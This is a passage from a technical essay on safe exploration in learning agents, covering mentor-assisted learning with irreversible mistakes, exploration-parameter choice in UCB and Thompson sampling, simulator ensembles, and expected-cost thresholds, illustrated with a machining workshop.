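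The 2024 algorithm protects the machine but doesn't try to earn reward, and the machine's condition after one part doesn't depend on the algorithm's past choices as it would in a Markov decision process. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which some mistakes are permanent and nothing resets the agent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same starting state. The separate run matters because under some definitions of regret, an agent is evaluated only in the states it reaches. An agent that has wrecked its machine then accumulates no further regret, since every action is equally useless.

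Plaut and colleagues get from ordinary online learning to this setting in three steps:

1. Turn an algorithm that sees the right answer in every round into one that asks for it only in a random share of rounds.
2. Add the familiarity test, so that the total harm from mistakes goes to zero.
3. Treat "harm" as any change in where the environment goes next. If the agent rarely makes a choice that could send the machine somewhere the mentor's choice would not, it will probably have nearly the same future as the mentor.

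The third step works because the agent never uses observed payoffs. The same behaviour therefore satisfies the bound for every definition of harm that fits the similarity assumption, including those the proof constructs from the environment's transition probabilities. A lasting difference can reduce the reward by up to one point in every remaining round, so the regret in reward is at most about T times the regret in harm.

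For one feature and a million parts, the agent asks about 31,600 random questions and makes about 32 mistakes. If L is 1, each has at most a 0.1% chance of sending the machine down a different path. The total chance is about 3%, and the expected loss is at most about 32,000 points, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Average regret still goes to zero in longer runs, but at this length the guarantee allows a 3% chance of permanent damage. With n features, that chance and the share of parts that need the machinist are both of order T^(−1/(2n+2)):

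| Number of features | Chance of lasting harm, and share of parts that need the mentor, over a million parts | Parts needed to reduce both to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The result is important mainly because it shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in an environment with infinitely many states and permanent mistakes. Earlier regret bounds of this kind required a finite number of states. For example, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes that the environment is one of finitely many Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states. Under this assumption, Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even if its adviser is mediocre, provided that the adviser takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will match the mentor.

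Asking for help removes the need for a numerical bound on how sharply the environment changes, but the designer has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The agent also needs a reliable way to measure how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, so that the agent doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation. In a workshop, these examples might come from a machinist's logbook.

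### Without a mentor

Without a mentor, the designer again needs a numerical bound. The act-or-abstain agent of Liaw and Plaut is given one familiar situation in which acting is beneficial, and the reward for acting changes by at most a known L per unit of distance. If every situation lies at distance T from the familiar one, regret must grow in proportion to T on some problem, because acting once could lose about L·T points and never acting could miss T points.

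When situations come from a fixed distribution, the algorithm abstains beyond a distance of ln T, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this distance is about 14, so a mistake within it loses at most about 14L points, which becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough run. The algorithm divides the nearby region into small cells and acts in each until results show that acting there is harmful. Its average regret goes to zero, but the designer must supply both L and the noise level.

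Overestimating L makes this agent less cautious within the trusted region. With one feature and a million rounds, the cells are 0.01 wide, and the agent stops acting in a cell only when its average reward there is clearly below −0.01L. If the true L is 1 but the designer assumes 100, the agent can keep acting in a cell where it loses nearly 1 point per round. SafeOpt becomes more cautious when its bound is too high, because it needs evidence that a trial is safe before running it, whereas this agent continues until it has evidence of harm.

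## How much uncertainty to assume

A designer who doesn't know how complex the environment is might assume extra uncertainty to be careful. Whether this makes the agent explore more or less depends on which end of its confidence intervals it uses. Suppose the current speed scores 0.6 on average, and the operator estimates that an untried speed would score 0.5, with a vibration margin of 1 unit. An upper confidence bound (UCB) agent uses the top of the score's interval. If the score is uncertain by 0.05, the top is 0.55 and the agent keeps the current speed. If the score is uncertain by 0.2, the top is 0.7 and the agent tries the new speed. A safe agent uses the bottom of the margin's interval, so it allows the new speed if the margin is uncertain by 0.5 units, but not if it is uncertain by 2, because the margin could then be negative.

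A single agent can use both optimistic and pessimistic estimates. The algorithm in *Safety by Design* (2026) uses optimistic estimates of reward, but for cost it uses the plausible estimate that leaves the fewest safe actions.

An interval that guides exploration well may still be a poor measure of danger. *UBP2* (2026) describes an agent that learns robot tasks from preferences between behaviours and gets a bonus for uncertain plans while it learns. Turning the bonus into a penalty at test time made the agent worse at most tasks. Its success rate fell from 86% to 51% on one task and from 78% to 31% on another. This was probably because the uncertainty showed where the agent could learn, rather than where it was likely to fail.

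### Exploring too little or too much

When only regret matters, exploring too little is usually the more expensive mistake. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, studied two settings whose scores have Gaussian noise with variance σ². Their version of UCB uses the setting with the highest value of

observed average + √(2θ·ln t / n),

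where t is the round, n the number of trials of that setting, and θ the designer's choice. They also studied Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average for each setting from its current beliefs and uses the setting with the highest draw. There, θ is the noise variance that the algorithm assumes. In both cases, a larger θ means more exploration.

If θ is below σ², regret in long runs grows roughly as T^(1 − θ/σ²). If θ is at least σ², regret approaches (2θ/Δ)·ln T, where Δ is the gap between the two averages. For a million rounds, with a variance of 1 and a gap of 1, these expressions give:

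| θ | Growth of regret | Value at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | T^0.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 ln T | 28 |
| 2 | 4 ln T | 55 |

Doubling θ from the correct value doubles the regret, while halving it changes how regret grows. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021), which Guo and colleagues build on, traces large regret to bad luck at the start. If the better setting's first few scores are unusually low, the agent rarely tries it again, and this takes less bad luck when θ is smaller.

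These are asymptotic rates, and the first row greatly overstates the regret at a million rounds. With θ = 0.5, the bonus for a setting tried only once reaches about 3.7 by the end of the run. The agent neglects the better setting throughout only if that setting's first score is at least about 4.7 below its average, which has a probability of about 1.2 in a million. The agent then loses nearly a million points, but this adds only about 1 point to the expected regret. Shorter periods of neglect add a few more points. At this length, θ = 0.5 may do slightly better on average than θ = 1. Over a trillion rounds, neglect for the whole run would add about 200 points to the expected regret, compared with a total regret of about 55 for θ = 1.

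Other work finds that a low θ does limited harm in some cases. *Little Exploration is All You Need* (2023) concludes that exploring slightly too little is not a severe problem in runs of moderate length. *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021) shows that a wrong variance hardly matters when the gap between settings is very small.

Even so, Guo and colleagues found the asymmetry in runs of only 5,000 rounds. They simulated 16 combinations of gap and noise and found the best θ for each. Halving that θ always added more regret than doubling it, from 1.1 to 4.7 times as much. The median ratio was 1.7 for UCB and 1.9 for Thompson sampling.

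Extra exploration also protects against other wrong assumptions. Suppose half of each score's deviation from its setting's average carries over to the next score. Fan and Glynn's results imply that UCB's regret then grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3), even if θ equals the true variance of the scores. Until θ reaches three times the variance, their lower bound still implies that regret grows at least as fast as some power of T. If the assumptions are correct, the chance that regret exceeds a large number x is roughly 1/x. Doubling the exploration lowers that chance to about 1/x² or less, but it also doubles the expected regret in long runs.

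### Choosing θ with an ensemble of simulators

The workshop may not know the noise variance, but it may have a log of past parts. A common method is to fit a simulator to the log, run each candidate θ in it and use the one that earns the most. Guo and colleagues call this Plug-In selection. They propose Uncertainty-Aware selection instead:

1. Fit a simulator to the log.
2. Create an ensemble of similar simulators whose parameters vary by about as much as the limited data leave them uncertain, for instance by refitting the simulator to random resamples of the log.
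3. Run every candidate θ in every simulator.
4. Use the θ with the highest average reward across the ensemble.

To see why this favours exploration, suppose speed A looks better in the log, where the estimated noise variance is 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. The true variance is 1 for both. In a long run, the noise in the better speed determines how much exploration is enough, so Plug-In selection picks a θ near 0.8. But B is better in some of the ensemble's simulators, and a θ of 0.8 is too low for those. As the run gets longer, they account for most of the average loss, so Uncertainty-Aware selection picks a θ of at least about 1.2. On the real machine, regret grows roughly as T^0.2 with Plug-In selection but only as ln T with Uncertainty-Aware selection.

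Guo and colleagues prove that regret never grows at a faster rate under Uncertainty-Aware selection than under Plug-In selection. With a large log, Uncertainty-Aware selection also has at least about a 1 in 4 chance of making regret grow logarithmically instead of as a power of T. The practical improvement is small, however, because a large log makes both estimates of the variance accurate. With 1,000 logged parts per speed, an estimate is typically off by 4% or 5%, and T^0.045 is less than 2 for a million rounds. The ensemble should therefore help most when the log is short.

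In a simulation with 25 logged trials, a gap of 1, a standard deviation of 3 and 5,000 rounds, Uncertainty-Aware selection had lower average regret than Plug-In selection. Its regret also varied less between logs, with the variance falling from 1,137 to 573 for UCB and from 869 to 363 for Thompson sampling. Values of θ that were too low accounted for 61% of the regret under Plug-In selection and 51% under Uncertainty-Aware selection.

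The ensemble favours candidates that lose little when the simulator is wrong, so it doesn't favour exploration in every problem. Suppose one candidate scores 100 in the fitted simulator, 105 if friction is slightly lower and 65 if it is slightly higher. Another scores 95, 96 and 92 in the same three cases. Plug-In selection picks the first, but averaging over the two equally likely errors gives 85 for the first and 94 for the second. For small errors, averaging changes a candidate's score by about half the score's curvature (how sharply it bends as the simulator's parameter changes) times the variance of the error in that parameter.

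Guo and colleagues tested this on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The candidates were sets of reward weights for training PPO on a robot whose mass, friction and damping were unknown. With logs of 20, 80 or 320 episodes, Uncertainty-Aware selection had the higher average performance in all six comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the differences were statistically significant. The method helped more in bad cases. With 20 episodes on Hopper, the average rose from 0.933 to 0.956, while the 10th percentile rose from 0.764 to 0.930. A more pessimistic rule, which ranked candidates by their 10th-percentile result in the ensemble, did worse than averaging in all six comparisons. These tests support the use of ensembles, but they varied only the reward weights, not the amount of exploration.

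The ensemble represents only the uncertainty that comes from having a small log. If the machine has changed since the workshop recorded the log, or if the log covers only safe speeds, all the simulators can be wrong in the same way.

### Weighing damage against a missed improvement

A safe agent's designer can also compare average outcomes, but has to put a price on damage. As an illustration, suppose the designer must choose between a small and a large complexity bound for SafeOpt. If vibration is complex, the small bound leads to a violation that costs V. If vibration is simple, the large bound stops the agent from finding a better speed, which costs G. If p is the probability that vibration is complex, the expected cost is pV for the small bound and (1 − p)G for the large one. The designer should use the large bound when

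pV > (1 − p)G, or equivalently p > G/(V + G).

With V = 1,000, G = 10 and p = 0.05, the small bound has an expected cost of 50 and the large one 9.5. The designer should use the large bound, even though vibration is probably simple, and should switch only if p is below about 1%. Cheaper violations change the answer:

| V | Expected cost of small bound | Expected cost of large bound | Better choice | Value of p above which the large bound is better |
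|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 9.5 | Large | 1% |
| 100 | 5 | 9.5 | Small | 9% |
| 20 | 1 | 9.5 | Small | 33% |

Medical decisions use the same kind of threshold. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) applies it to atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can cause strokes. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the probability of the disorder needed to manage a patient as having it falls from 38% to 22%.

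The calculation assumes that too small a bound always leads to a violation. When Fiedler and colleagues tested a norm bound that was too low, it led to a violation 13% of the time on the worst function. At that rate, the expected cost of the small bound falls from 50 to 6.5, and the small bound becomes the better choice. But if a wrecked spindle also stops production for months, V has to include those losses.

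When violations do little harm, an agent can start with little pessimism and add more later. *SHAPO* (2026) recommends this because strong pessimism would suppress exploration while data are scarce. But if the first violation can end the run, the agent needs the most caution at the start, when it has the least data.

The same probability weighting could help choose a point on the Pareto frontier for unknown smoothness, with V and G replaced by the regret at each smoothness exponent.

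### Paying a mentor or collecting data

Suppose the designer can ask an experienced machinist whether vibration is complex, and the answer is certain to be right. The designer then always chooses the correct bound and loses only the points charged for the answer. The answer is worth up to 9.5 points when V = 1,000 and up to 5 when V = 100, which is the expected loss from the best choice without it. If the agent has to ask about individual parts instead, the total charge depends on how often it asks. A thousand questions at 0.01 points each add up to 10 points, slightly more than the expected loss from using the large bound. Plaut and colleagues' result that some agents must keep asking indefinitely therefore matters for the points lost as well as for safety.

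Data from similar machines can't show for certain whether a machine is complex, and even moderately good data can be worth nothing. Suppose an analysis of old records gives a warning for 90% of complex machines and 20% of simple ones, and the designer uses the large bound after a warning and the small one otherwise. With V = 1,000, the expected cost is 5 from missed complex machines and 1.9 from false alarms. The total, 6.9, is 2.6 less than without the analysis, so the designer should pay at most 2.6 for it. If the analysis detects only 80% of complex machines, the probability that vibration is complex is still 1.3% when there is no warning. That is above the 1% threshold, so the designer should use the large bound whatever the result, and the analysis has no value.

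Records from normal operation may also contain nothing about the actions that matter. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells out every day. Its sales records don't show whether customers would have bought more. To find out, the shop has to order more stock, and it loses money if demand hasn't changed. Parikh and colleagues prove that in such cases a change can't be detected without risking a loss. They propose limiting the loss by experimenting on a random sample of shops or machines for a fixed period while the others continue as before.

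In a simulation of a fleet of vending machines, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than a few percent when stocking mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive and demand had changed at only a few machines, updating the simulator from routine data worked best. When demand had changed at many machines, experiments usually worked best.

A workshop with 20 identical machines can use the same idea. If it uses the large bound on all of them, the expected loss is 190 points. If it first tests the small bound on one machine, it has a 5% chance of losing 1,000 points, an expected loss of 50. All 20 machines can use the better speed if the test succeeds, and the other 19 keep the large bound if it fails. This works only if the machines really are alike and one test settles the question. Parikh and colleagues' method also uses the current simulator to calculate the permitted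 loss, so the real loss can exceed the limit if the simulator underestimates the harm from a bad trial.

### Where the probability comes from

The rule requires values for V and G and two numerical bounds, one of which must be high enough even for a complex machine. Engineers can often estimate the price of a spindle or the gain from a faster speed, but they can rarely derive a norm bound, and the probability p is even harder to obtain.

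The agent's own safe trials may not change p at all. Trials at 1,000 rpm can't distinguish a nearly flat safety margin from one that drops sharply before the speed reaches 1,050 rpm, so Bayes' rule leaves the relative probability of the two unchanged.

Experience with comparable machines provides some evidence about p, but a designer would need to see about 300 of them, all simple, to be 95% confident that p is below 1%. A designer who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely would need only about 100 for the average estimate of p to fall below 1%. The starting belief therefore affects the decision even with a long record.

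A wrong probability can also cancel the benefit of a correct threshold. In a medical screening example from *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. Some patients have a true probability of 40%, but an overconfident model estimates 23%, which is below the threshold, so the screening misses them.

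A learning agent that assumes too little uncertainty may never collect the evidence that would correct it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example in which safe actions score 1/2 on average and each risky action averages either 1/4 or 3/4. Thompson sampling starts a run of T rounds believing that each risky action has only a 1 in T² chance of being good. It almost never tries one, so it is unlikely to find out that the belief is wrong. If a risky action is good, the agent loses about 1/4 point per round for the whole run.

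A designer who can't estimate p could choose the bound with the smaller worst-case loss. Here that is the large bound, even if complex vibration is extremely unlikely, because it loses at most 10 points while the small bound can lose 1,000. Cohen and Hutter's pessimism parameter lets an agent ignore sufficiently improbable worlds, but the designer must still choose the probability threshold.

A rough range for p is sometimes enough to choose a bound. When V is 1,000, the large bound is better for every p between 2% and 10%. A range of 0.1% to 5% is too wide, because which bound is better depends on where p falls within it. If the damage would lose a million points, the small bound is justified only when p is below about 1 in 100,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, the designer would need to check about 300,000 comparable machines and find that all of them were simple.
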